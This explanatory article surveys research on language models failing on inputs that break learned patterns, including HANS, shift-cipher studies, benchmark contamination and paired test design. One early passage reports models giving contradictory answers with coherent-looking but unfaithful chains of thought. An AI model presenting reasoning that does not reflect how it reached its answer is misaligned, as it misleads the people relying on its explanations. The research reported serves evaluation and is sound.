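# How reliably language models handle inputs that break learned patterns

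## Learned regularities and the inputs that break them

A language model is a program that continues text using regularities it learned from its training text. Those regularities usually lead to the right answer, but some inputs break them. Suppose a prompt states that "+" now means subtraction and then asks for 2+2. The correct answer is 0, but a model might answer 4. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce their tests in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. The arithmetic is easy under either rule, so a model that answers 4 has probably used the usual meaning of "+" rather than made a mistake in subtraction.

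### What a model expects before the details

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, developers run real text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that the word that came next in the text gets a higher probability. After "2+2=" that word is nearly always "4", so training pushes the probability of "4" close to one. This happens whether the model has learned to add or has only memorized the string, because both give the same next word.

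The training distribution is the mix of text a model is trained on, with each kind of text weighted by how often it occurs. A learned regularity is a pattern that held often enough in that mix for the model to predict it. An input is out-of-distribution if inputs of its kind were rare or absent in the mix. This is a matter of degree. For example, plenty of textbooks contain sums in base 9, but far more contain sums in base 10.

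A prior is a model's preference for an answer before it takes the details of the input into account. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered Yes to both, or No to both, and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. They present preliminary evidence that a built-in preference for Yes or No causes this. The rate of these contradictory answers reached 13% in some production models. It was 0.37% in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of thought, or intermediate steps, before answering), and 0.04% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode on.

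A model needs priors to interpret a typing error or a vague request. Priors lead to wrong answers when the input contains everything needed to answer correctly but the model follows the prior instead.

A shortcut is a cue that usually gives the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image-recognition networks that recognised cows well on grassland but failed on cows at the beach, because grass had been a good enough predictor of "cow" in training. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

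### Three ways an input can break a pattern

The redefined "+" is a contradicted regularity, meaning that the input sets a rule that conflicts with a learned pattern. A model that fails on such an input tends to give the specific wrong answer that the learned pattern would produce, which can be called the shortcut answer (here, 4).

Now suppose the prompt assigns the subtraction rule to a symbol that rarely appears in the model's training data. This is a missing regularity: no learned pattern favours 4 or helps with the correct answer, so the model has to rely on the stated rule. Errors should vary more here, since no single wrong answer is favoured in advance. Thimmaiah and colleagues built both versions, taking their unfamiliar symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), a follow-up, also uses both versions.

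In the third case, the usual rules hold, but the input contains an irrelevant cue, something that normally goes with a particular answer but has no bearing on the correct answer here. Geirhos and colleagues mention an image model that labelled a lush, empty hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They also cite work on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, in which the presence of the word "not" alone was enough to pick the correct line of argument more often than chance. A model can answer such inputs correctly by following the usual rules, provided the cue does not decide its answer.

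Real inputs often mix these cases. A famous puzzle with one condition changed contradicts the expected ending and also contains much familiar wording that no longer matters. Distinguishing the cases is still useful because a model can be good at one and poor at another. For example, a model that succeeds with strange symbols can apply a new rule, but it may still fail to apply that rule against a strong prior.

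### HANS: a shortcut caught in a language model

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) gave the clearest early demonstration in language in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The usual training set, MNLI, has 392,702 sentence pairs, and models of the time scored well on its test questions. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models relied on word overlap, answering "implied" whenever every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise.

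The HANS test set covers three suspected heuristics, each a narrower version of the one before. For each heuristic, it has five sentence templates in which the heuristic gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 examples, for a total of 30,000. The nouns and verbs were chosen to combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not find the answer from which event is more likely. Every verb also occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the test needed.

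| Heuristic: the premise implies... | Example where it fails | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT accuracy where it holds / fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 95% / 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 99% / 4% |
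| any complete grammatical unit in it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98% / 16% |

BERT, the strongest of the four models in the study, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its HANS scores of 4% and 16% were far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was consistently wrong in the predicted direction. It scored 0% on the simplest item type, where the hypothesis only swaps the subject and object.

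People did not show this lopsided pattern, so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain it. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and their accuracy was almost the same whether the right answer was "implied" (75%) or "not implied" (77%). Three annotators with training in linguistics averaged 97%.

The training counts in the table explain much of why models rely on the heuristics. Examples that support the heuristics outnumber those that contradict them by at least eight to one, and even the contradicting examples were weak evidence. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model can fit those by learning a second shortcut about negation.

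McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new sentence pairs of the HANS types. BERT's accuracy rose to 100%, after rounding, in all six cells. To check whether it had memorised templates, they repeated the retraining with some sentence types left out. On sentences such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", which does not imply that the senator saw the actor, BERT went from 1% to 93% without having trained on that type. But when they left out the passive premises that do imply their paired sentence, accuracy on those fell from 100% to 0%. The remaining examples had probably taught the model a new shortcut, that a passive premise never implies anything.

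These models are long obsolete, so their HANS scores don't show how current systems perform. But the method is still useful. Researchers predict the specific error that a shortcut would cause, then build inputs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Why a high benchmark score does not settle the matter

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions with known answers. Traditionally, researchers split one body of data at random into a training part and a test part, so every accidental regularity in the first also appears in the second. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had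 learned location. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or position would all have passed the original test, and adding more test images of the same kind would not have distinguished between them.

Language models train on scraped web text, where nobody controls the split between training and test data. This adds the problem of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items they call semantic duplicates, which are worded differently from a test question but pose the same problem. The search covered only 1% of the pretraining text, plus all the later training sets. It still found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a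 set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in their CodeForces set of competitive programming tasks. None of the standard filtering methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

They trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewordings of half of MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. Accuracy did not change on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. This is weak evidence on its own, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on those puzzles to begin with (28%, against about 24% for guessing), but gains on the other benchmarks they trained on mostly failed to carry over too. The model seems to have learned what MuSR questions are like. This is harder to deal with than memorised answers, because testing on held-out questions from the same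 benchmark does not reveal it.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much heavy contamination can raise benchmark scores. Training a small model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks gave an average score of 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for 15,000 clean examples. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%. A middling score could therefore come from a moderate amount of clean data or a small amount of contaminated data, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

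High scores still have some value, but evidence about how models handle broken patterns has to come from comparing matched inputs. The familiar regularity holds in the default condition but not in the altered condition.

### What reliability means here

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure because it does not capture every part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates reliability from capability and divides it into parts that include consistency (the same behaviour when the same task is run again), robustness (how a system degrades when conditions depart from normal) and predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail). It warns that better capability does not automatically bring better reliability. For inputs that break learned patterns, it is most useful to define reliability strictly, as being right on every such input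 each time it is run.

If errors are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting through 50 tasks without a mistake (0.98 to the power of 50). Errors caused by a shortcut are usually not independent, though. They recur on the same inputs, as BERT's did on swapped subjects and objects, so running the model several times and taking the most common answer will tend to return the shortcut answer with more apparent confidence. A benchmark score doesn't show whether a 2% error rate is spread across all inputs or concentrated on one kind, and the two cases call for different precautions.

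### Missing ability or misplaced habit

Researchers disagree about what these failures show. Some take them as a sign that the models do not reason, or reason much less than their results suggest. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes the working hypothesis of Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In this view, the chain of thought is somewhat like mumbling to jog one's memory. As partial support, Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no drop in performance on a formal reasoning task. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whose own study found reasoning models solving visual puzzles through surface shortcuts, agrees that reasoning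 training improves accuracy. But she wants models to reach right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust answers nobody can check. She also draws a comparison with a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

Geirhos and colleagues turn this caution into a rule that researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. This seems sound as a rule about the burden of proof, but it cannot establish that the ability is absent, and they say explicitly that they do not intend it to.

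The rival explanation is that models have the ability but a bias sometimes overrides it. There is some support for this in the HANS paper, where McCoy and colleagues cite separate evidence that BERT could keep track of subjects and objects, and conclude that MNLI had not made clear how that information bears on inference. People make similar errors. In an experiment they cite, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin, though few would conclude from this that those readers cannot parse English. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) take a middle position after testing GPT-4 and other models of its time on eleven tasks with altered rules. Accuracy on most tasks stayed above chance but was consistently lower than under the default rules, which they interpret as a mix of some abstract skill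 and narrow procedures that do not transfer.

Recent results make the strongest claims about language models' limits hard to defend. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics, and Kambhampati does not dispute the result. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that Apple's much-discussed negative findings reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. All the researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that failures found in smaller open models may not occur in the newest systems.

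The two readings predict different results. If a bias causes the errors, they should cluster on the shortcut answer, and accuracy should recover when the misleading cue is removed or the model gets more room to work through the problem. If the model lacks the procedure, unfamiliar symbols should cause as much trouble as misleading ones, and the extra room should help little. Both could be true of the same model on different tasks. Tal Linzen, a co-author of HANS now at New York University and Google, told Quanta that he wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

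## How error rates follow rarity in the training data

BERT failed on HANS largely because its training set contained few sentences that went against word overlap. R. Thomas McCoy, who led that study, later made a more general argument about models trained on web text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the task that takes up most of a language model's training, predicting the next word, and asked where a system shaped by that task should go wrong on other tasks. (Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each word from the words before it.)

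They predicted that a model would be less accurate when web text rarely contains the task, when the correct output is an improbable piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is improbable. These effects would be unsurprising in creative writing, but the predictions also covered deterministic tasks, where each input has only one right answer. One such task is reversing a list of words, which someone who knows how can do whether or not the result is a sensible sentence.

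McCoy and colleagues argue that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, not that models can't do the harder ones. Such a comparison only requires treating both conditions the same way, so they used simple prompts that ask for the answer directly, even though they knew that other prompts give higher scores. Likewise, a newer model's higher scores don't refute the argument unless the gap between the conditions also closes.

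### The shift cipher

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. Decoding moves each letter back by the same number. For example, "Fgnl urer" was encoded with a shift of 13. F is the 6th letter, and moving back 13 places, wrapping from A to Z, gives the 19th letter, S (6 − 13 + 26 = 19). In the same way, g becomes t, n becomes a and l becomes y, so the first word is "Stay", and the second is "here". With a shift of 12, "Stay here" would be encoded as "Efmk tqdq", and decoding it would take the same steps with a different number.

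In C4, a large public collection of web text, McCoy and colleagues found ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places over 100 times as often as ciphers that shift by 12. People on puzzle forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide hints and spoilers. It is convenient because 13 is half of the alphabet's 26 letters, so the same operation encodes and decodes. No such custom exists for 12. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, since 1 is the simplest example and Julius Caesar used 3.

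A model that had learned the general procedure for decoding shift ciphers should do about equally well at every shift, or perhaps slightly worse at larger ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3 and about half at a shift of 13, which are the three common shifts. It decoded only 2% at a shift of 2, and less than 3% at every other shift. When given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

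Accuracy doesn't follow frequency perfectly. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4, which is plausible but hard to check because OpenAI has not published that text.

### How a probable answer can beat the correct one

Bayes' rule gives a more formal version of the argument. The probability of an output, given the input, is

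P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input).

The last term is the same for every candidate answer, so the best answer is the one with the largest product of the other two. The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well a candidate fits the input. The prior, P(output), measures how probable the candidate is as a piece of text. In a deterministic task, the likelihood should be zero for every answer except the right one, and then the prior makes no difference. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so a wrong answer with a high enough prior can still have the largest product.

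One test sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", encoded with a shift of 13. Its last word becomes "bjy", whereas "own" would have become "bja". The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Candidate for the last word | Likelihood | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl (correct) | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 |
| own | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The evidence favours "owl" by 18 to 1, but the prior favours "own" by 1,000 to 1, so "own" is about 56 times as probable. The correct answer, "owl", would be more probable only if the model gave "own" a likelihood below 0.0009.

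GPT-4 answered "own". McCoy and colleagues made a set of such items by taking ordinary sentences and changing one word to an unlikely one with a similar spelling. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one, a shortcut like BERT's on HANS. In another case, people whose names "were chanted" became people whose names "were changed".

If a model has barely learned a task, its likelihoods should be nearly the same for every candidate, so its output should depend almost entirely on the prior. At a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, and another as a version of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". But at a shift of 2, it decoded a sentence that should have begun "This decision was influenced" as "This decryption was engineered". "Decryption" is a much rarer word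 than "decision", so the general prior can't explain that error. McCoy and colleagues think that the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and decoding, made related words more likely in the answer.

Bayes' rule describes the problem that the model has to solve. A system that solves it imperfectly should show these biases however it works inside, even if it does not calculate a likelihood and a prior separately.

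### Results across eleven tasks

The 2023 preprint covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. McCoy, Yao and colleagues added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (October 2024). The eleven tasks include ciphers, sorting, counting, arithmetic and recalling the birthdays of public figures.

To vary the probability of the output, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and finally shuffled the result ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). An older model, GPT-2, supplied the probability estimates. To vary the probability of the task, they paired a common task with a rare one that needs much the same steps. GPT-4's results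 show the size of the effects:

| What varies | Task | Accuracy, probable or common version | Accuracy, improbable or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Output | Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Output | Forming an acronym that is a common or a rare word | 76% | 67% |
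| Task | Acronyms from first letters, or from second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Encoding Pig Latin, or an invented variant ending in "-uv" | 39% | 13% |
| Task | Calculating (9/5)x + 32, or (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Task | Sorting words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "-ay". The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so many web pages contain worked examples of it, while (7/5)x + 31 has no special use.

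McCoy and colleagues have a good control for the possibility that the rare tasks are simply harder, as reverse alphabetical order might be for anyone. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending numerical order appear about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting backwards is not a problem in itself.

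In the journal version, the effect of output probability was statistically significant for every model on every task in that comparison, except that Gemini 1.0 scored 0% on shift ciphers regardless of the output and Claude 3 showed no clear effect on acronyms. Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks. The main exception was birthdays, where all five models did much better on higher-probability inputs. This fits the theory, since a model can decode an unfamiliar word if it has learned the procedure, but nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the model must have learned about that person in training.

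### What changes when a model can work step by step

These prompts asked for an immediate answer, so some of the errors may have occurred because the model could not work through intermediate steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time. Accuracy averaged 32% across the 25 shifts, whereas it had been zero for most shifts when the model answered immediately. Even then, changing only the probability of the answer, from nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw" to common words such as "shrines", could raise accuracy from 26% to 70%.

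Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then recovered between 20 and 25, presumably because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. It also jumped at a shift of 13, which should have been the hardest because it is the furthest from either end. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 combined memorisation with a real but error-prone form of reasoning. When they gave it an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, its accuracy was close to perfect, so it could do the arithmetic behind the cipher but applied it badly to letters.

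In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the September 2024 preview of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. On the shift cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable. Accuracy rose with output probability in all four tasks where they varied the output, although o1 often did much better than the earlier models overall.

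The effect of task rarity was much weaker. Across five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both tasks in each pair. It got 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when using second letters. Differences can be hard to detect when scores are this high, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that the first letter no longer helped, o1 sorted substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also did better at decoding ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the decoded sentences were improbable.

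OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users but reported its length in tokens, which gave another measure of difficulty. For shift ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens on the rare versions than on the common ones, even where accuracy was nearly identical. The other three pairs showed almost no difference. Improbable outputs took more tokens in all four tasks. So o1 could sometimes reach equal accuracy on the harder version by using more tokens.

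### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4 and o1, and no one seems to have fully replicated the results on the leading models of 2026. The closest tests use models released up to early 2025.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested decoding on English and nonsense words. GPT-4o scored 100% on English words at a shift of 3, 80% at 6 and 68% at 9, compared with 28%, 40% and 32% on nonsense words. Each figure is based on only 25 items, but the gap between English and nonsense words is too large to be noise. Musawi and Lu attribute it to contamination, suggesting that GPT-4o had memorised the encoded forms of some English words. The Bayesian account would predict a gap even without memorised examples, because nonsense words have a low prior probability.

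The encoding results are better evidence for memorisation. An encoded message looks like gibberish whether or not the original is English, so the probability of the output should matter little. Yet at a shift of 3, GPT-4o encoded 64% of the English texts correctly and only 4% of the nonsense ones. At shifts of 6 and 9, it got almost none of either right. Input probability seems to matter here, probably because the model relied on having seen those particular words in that cipher.

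They also tried one nonsense item on DeepSeek-R1. The model decoded it correctly, but the influence of the prior was visible in its chain of thought, which repeatedly included the objection that the result "does not make sense in English". In the other direction it failed all five times, usually by putting two letters in the wrong order. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, often ran out of tokens repeating the same objection before it gave a final answer.

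*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a study of automatically written instructions, tested models on the shift cipher. With a plain chain-of-thought prompt, Llama 3.1 405B averaged 44% across all 25 shifts and GPT-4o averaged 80%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored between 94% and 98%, depending on its reasoning-effort setting. At the highest setting it made about 10 errors in 625 items. Even if all of them fell on the 22 rare shifts, its accuracy there would be about 98%, so task rarity had little remaining effect. But the study used only high-probability words, so it doesn't show whether output probability still affected o3-mini. In o1, that effect was more persistent than the effect of task rarity.

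### Experiments that control the training data

The studies so far had to guess what was in the training data from public collections of web text. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, instead generated all the data themselves and trained models on it from scratch. Each input is a short string of letters. One operation shifts every letter by 13 places in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end of the string. The main problems apply two operations in a row, and the model writes out the string after each.

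The models got 100% of outputs exactly right on pairs of operations from the training data. This fell to 0.01% when the test paired familiar operations in a new way, and to 0% when it included an operation the models had never seen. The errors were larger when everything in the test was new than when only the pairing was. Edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to correct an output (here apparently as a fraction of its length), rose from 0 to 0.30 in the first case and to 0.13 in the second.

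Some failures show what the models had learned. In one experiment, the training data contained every pair of operations except two letter shifts in a row. Two shifts of 13 cancel out, so ABCD should become NOPQ and then ABCD again. The models wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but almost never gave the right answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models followed the most similar pair from training, which here would mean moving a letter in the second step and ending with OPQN. In another experiment, the training data contained the two operations in only one order, and the models had to apply them in the other. They got every intermediate string wrong but every final answer right, because these two operations give the same result in either order.

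Length and format had similar effects. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach the usual length. Accuracy fell as the number of stray tokens in the prompt grew, and it fell most when they appeared in the string itself or in the names of the operations.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the expected test error is at most the training error, plus 2BΔ, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. B is the largest possible error on one item. Δ measures how much the training and test data differ, from 0 when they have the same distribution to 1 when they have nothing in common. Because this is only an upper limit on the error, it does not show that a model must do badly on unfamiliar data. Evidence that models do worse on such data has to come from the experiments. Once Δ reaches one half, 2BΔ is already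 as large as the worst possible error, so the limit rules nothing out.

These models were tiny, and the smallest had only 62,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Zhao and colleagues found similar trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and when they fine-tuned two existing models with 8 and 14 billion, which resolves much of the concern about size. The narrowness of the data is a bigger problem. Training on only a few pairs of operations does little to push a model toward a general rule for combining them, whereas web text contains a vast number of procedures in many combinations. The two existing models had that broader background, but fine-tuning on such narrow data may have overridden it. A small amount of the missing data was also enough to fix the problem, as accuracy on the new operations rose quickly when they made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.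 The results are therefore good evidence that a gap in the training data can cause failure, but it is hard to infer from them how many such gaps a leading model still has.

A puzzle makes it easier to separate rarity from difficulty. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on solutions to a million random boards of the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. But it failed on a board one move from completion and on an already solved board, where it moved tiles instead of stopping. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

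Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably had no starting boards that easy. Every solution ends with nearly finished boards, but they come after a long series of moves and never at the start of the text. Bhatia notes that a human learner would do the opposite and fail on the hard boards first.

### A gradient, with exceptions

In the large models, accuracy usually declines gradually as a task gets rarer. Pig Latin has several variants that differ only in the ending they add to words that start with a vowel. In a public collection of training text, McCoy and colleagues counted 68 mentions of "-way", 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay" and 8 of "-hay". GPT-4's encoding accuracy rose with the frequency of the variant, from 23% to 42%. When the models counted the words in a list, most did best on common totals such as multiples of 10.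 GPT-4's accuracy tracked how often a number appears in web text more closely than it tracked the number's size.

Scoring can make a gradual decline look abrupt, because a single wrong letter makes the whole message count as wrong. GPT-4o got 82% of English texts right at a shift of 3 and 40% at a shift of 6 (encoding and decoding combined), but its error rate per character only rose from 4% to 22%. Scoring doesn't explain every steep drop. GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 edits from the correct sentence at a shift of 13 and 68.4 edits at a shift of 10, where many were unrelated to the input. Error rates seem to change fastest among the rarest tasks, where a few training examples determine whether a model can carry out a procedure or only guess.

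Rarity alone does not explain every result. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which McCoy and colleagues take as a sign of a more general decoding method, although it still did best on shifts around 13. GPT-4's near-perfect score on the number version of the cipher is harder to explain by frequency, since web text can't contain many shift ciphers written in numbers. But adding and subtracting small numbers is very common, and a rare task may cause little trouble if each of its steps is familiar.

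People also show this kind of unevenness. McCoy and colleagues suspected that humans would be less sensitive to probability than models, but they did not test any people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on causal reasoning questions. People averaged 71%. Small changes in wording often caused errors in both groups, and the two groups tended to get the same kinds of question wrong. The models' results still helped to predict human accuracy after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were, so common wording can't be the only reason for the shared errors.

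## How a test separates following the input from reciting a pattern

A model's correct answer to 27 + 35 may come from addition or from memory. To tell which, a test has to change the task so that adding and recalling give different answers. Wu and colleagues did this by asking for sums in base 9.

### Building a matched pair

The test breaks the regularity that written sums are nearly always in base 10. In the default condition, the prompt gives the base as 10, and the correct answer to 27 + 35 is 62. The altered condition changes only the stated base, to 9. There, 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, so the last digit is 3, the 1 carries, and the correct answer is 63. A model that ignores the stated base answers 62, the shortcut answer.

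Testers should write down the shortcut answer before they run any model, because in hindsight almost any wrong answer resembles some familiar pattern. This also exposes items where the shortcut gives the correct answer. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in both base 9 and base 10 because nothing carries, so a correct answer would not show which rule the model followed. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, built 67 "trap" problems by changing one detail of an existing problem so that its usual method no longer applied. They stored the usual method with each trap as a runnable program. They required the program's output to differ from the correct answer by far more than the 5% their grader allows, and the smallest difference was 13%.

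The edit should also be small, so that little else changes with it. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested everyday choices in which an unstated requirement rules out the obvious option, such as walking to a nearby car wash when the car has to be there. In their CORE-100 benchmark, the two versions of a question differ in length by at most two words, and swapping "couch" for "lamp" can reverse the right answer. Edits this small are hard to make. Of the 100 pairs they audited from their other, looser benchmark, only 4 met the same standard.

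A program can then generate as many new sums as the test needs, so that no model has been trained on the exact items, and compute both answers for each. Word problems need a template with slots for names and numbers, and a way to recompute the answer.

Each item needs several runs, because models normally pick each token partly at random. Testers can turn down the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing so just to get steadier scores. On a true/false question, a model that is right 60% of the time would become right every time, and one that is right 40% of the time would become wrong every time, so the scores would no longer show how close both cases were.

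### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

In an invariance test, the input changes but the right answer does not. This catches models that react to something irrelevant, such as a person's name. In a sensitivity test, a small change to the input changes the right answer, as when an arithmetic problem switches from base 10 to base 9. This catches models that keep giving the original answer. Neither test is enough alone. For example, a model that gives the same answer to everything passes every invariance test.

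Both kinds of test took their modern form in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems. One of its invariance tests replaced place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet counts as positive or negative. Google's commercial classifier failed 20.8% of these cases. CheckList also has "directional expectation" tests, in which the output may move only one way. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more positive. The idea came from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks how two outputs relate and so often doesn't require knowing the right answer for either input.

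Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) focused on sensitivity in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They edited test items from ten datasets by hand, usually so that the right answer changed, and gave a model credit only if it answered every item in a set correctly. They wrote the edits without checking them against a model, because choosing edits that fool one model would tie the test to that model's quirks.

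### Measures

The simplest measure is the default-altered gap:

gap = accuracy in the default condition − accuracy in the altered condition

A model that scores 95% on the original problems and 70% on the altered versions has a gap of 25 points. The altered problems include some that the model could not have solved in either version, so Ran and colleagues count a failure only when the same model solved the original. If a model solves 80 of 100 originals and then fails the altered versions of 20 of those 80, its failure rate is 25%.

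A second measure shows whether the errors are the predicted ones:

shortcut share = shortcut answers ÷ all wrong answers in the altered condition

If a model gives 30 wrong answers and 24 of them are the shortcut answer, the shortcut's share of errors is 80%. This measure is useful only when a question has more than one possible wrong answer. If the only options are "walk" and "drive", every error is the shortcut answer, so the share is always 100%.

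The paired score gives credit only for complete pairs:

paired score = pairs with both answers right ÷ all pairs

Li and colleagues show why questions should be scored in pairs. If every question is about getting a car washed, a model that always answers "drive" scores 100%. If each question has a partner in which the car isn't needed, such as buying a gift card at the car wash, the same model gets every partner wrong and its paired score is 0%. Flipping a coin would give a paired score of 25%. The default-altered gap is misleading in both cases. It is −100 points for the model, because "walk" is the familiar answer here, and zero for the coin.

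The paired score also depends on how the errors are spread across pairs. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 answers right across 100 pairs. If its 40 errors fall in 40 different pairs, the paired score is 60%, but if they fill 20 pairs, it is 80%. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) starts from the fact that accuracy limits which paired scores are possible, so accuracy and the paired score should be reported together.

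Li and colleagues mainly report a softer version, which they call selectivity:

S = P("drive" when the car is needed) − P("drive" when it is not)

A model that outputs "drive" for 95% of the inputs in the first half and 25% in the second has a selectivity of 0.70. Its average accuracy over both halves is 85%, so testing only the first would overstate it by 10 points.

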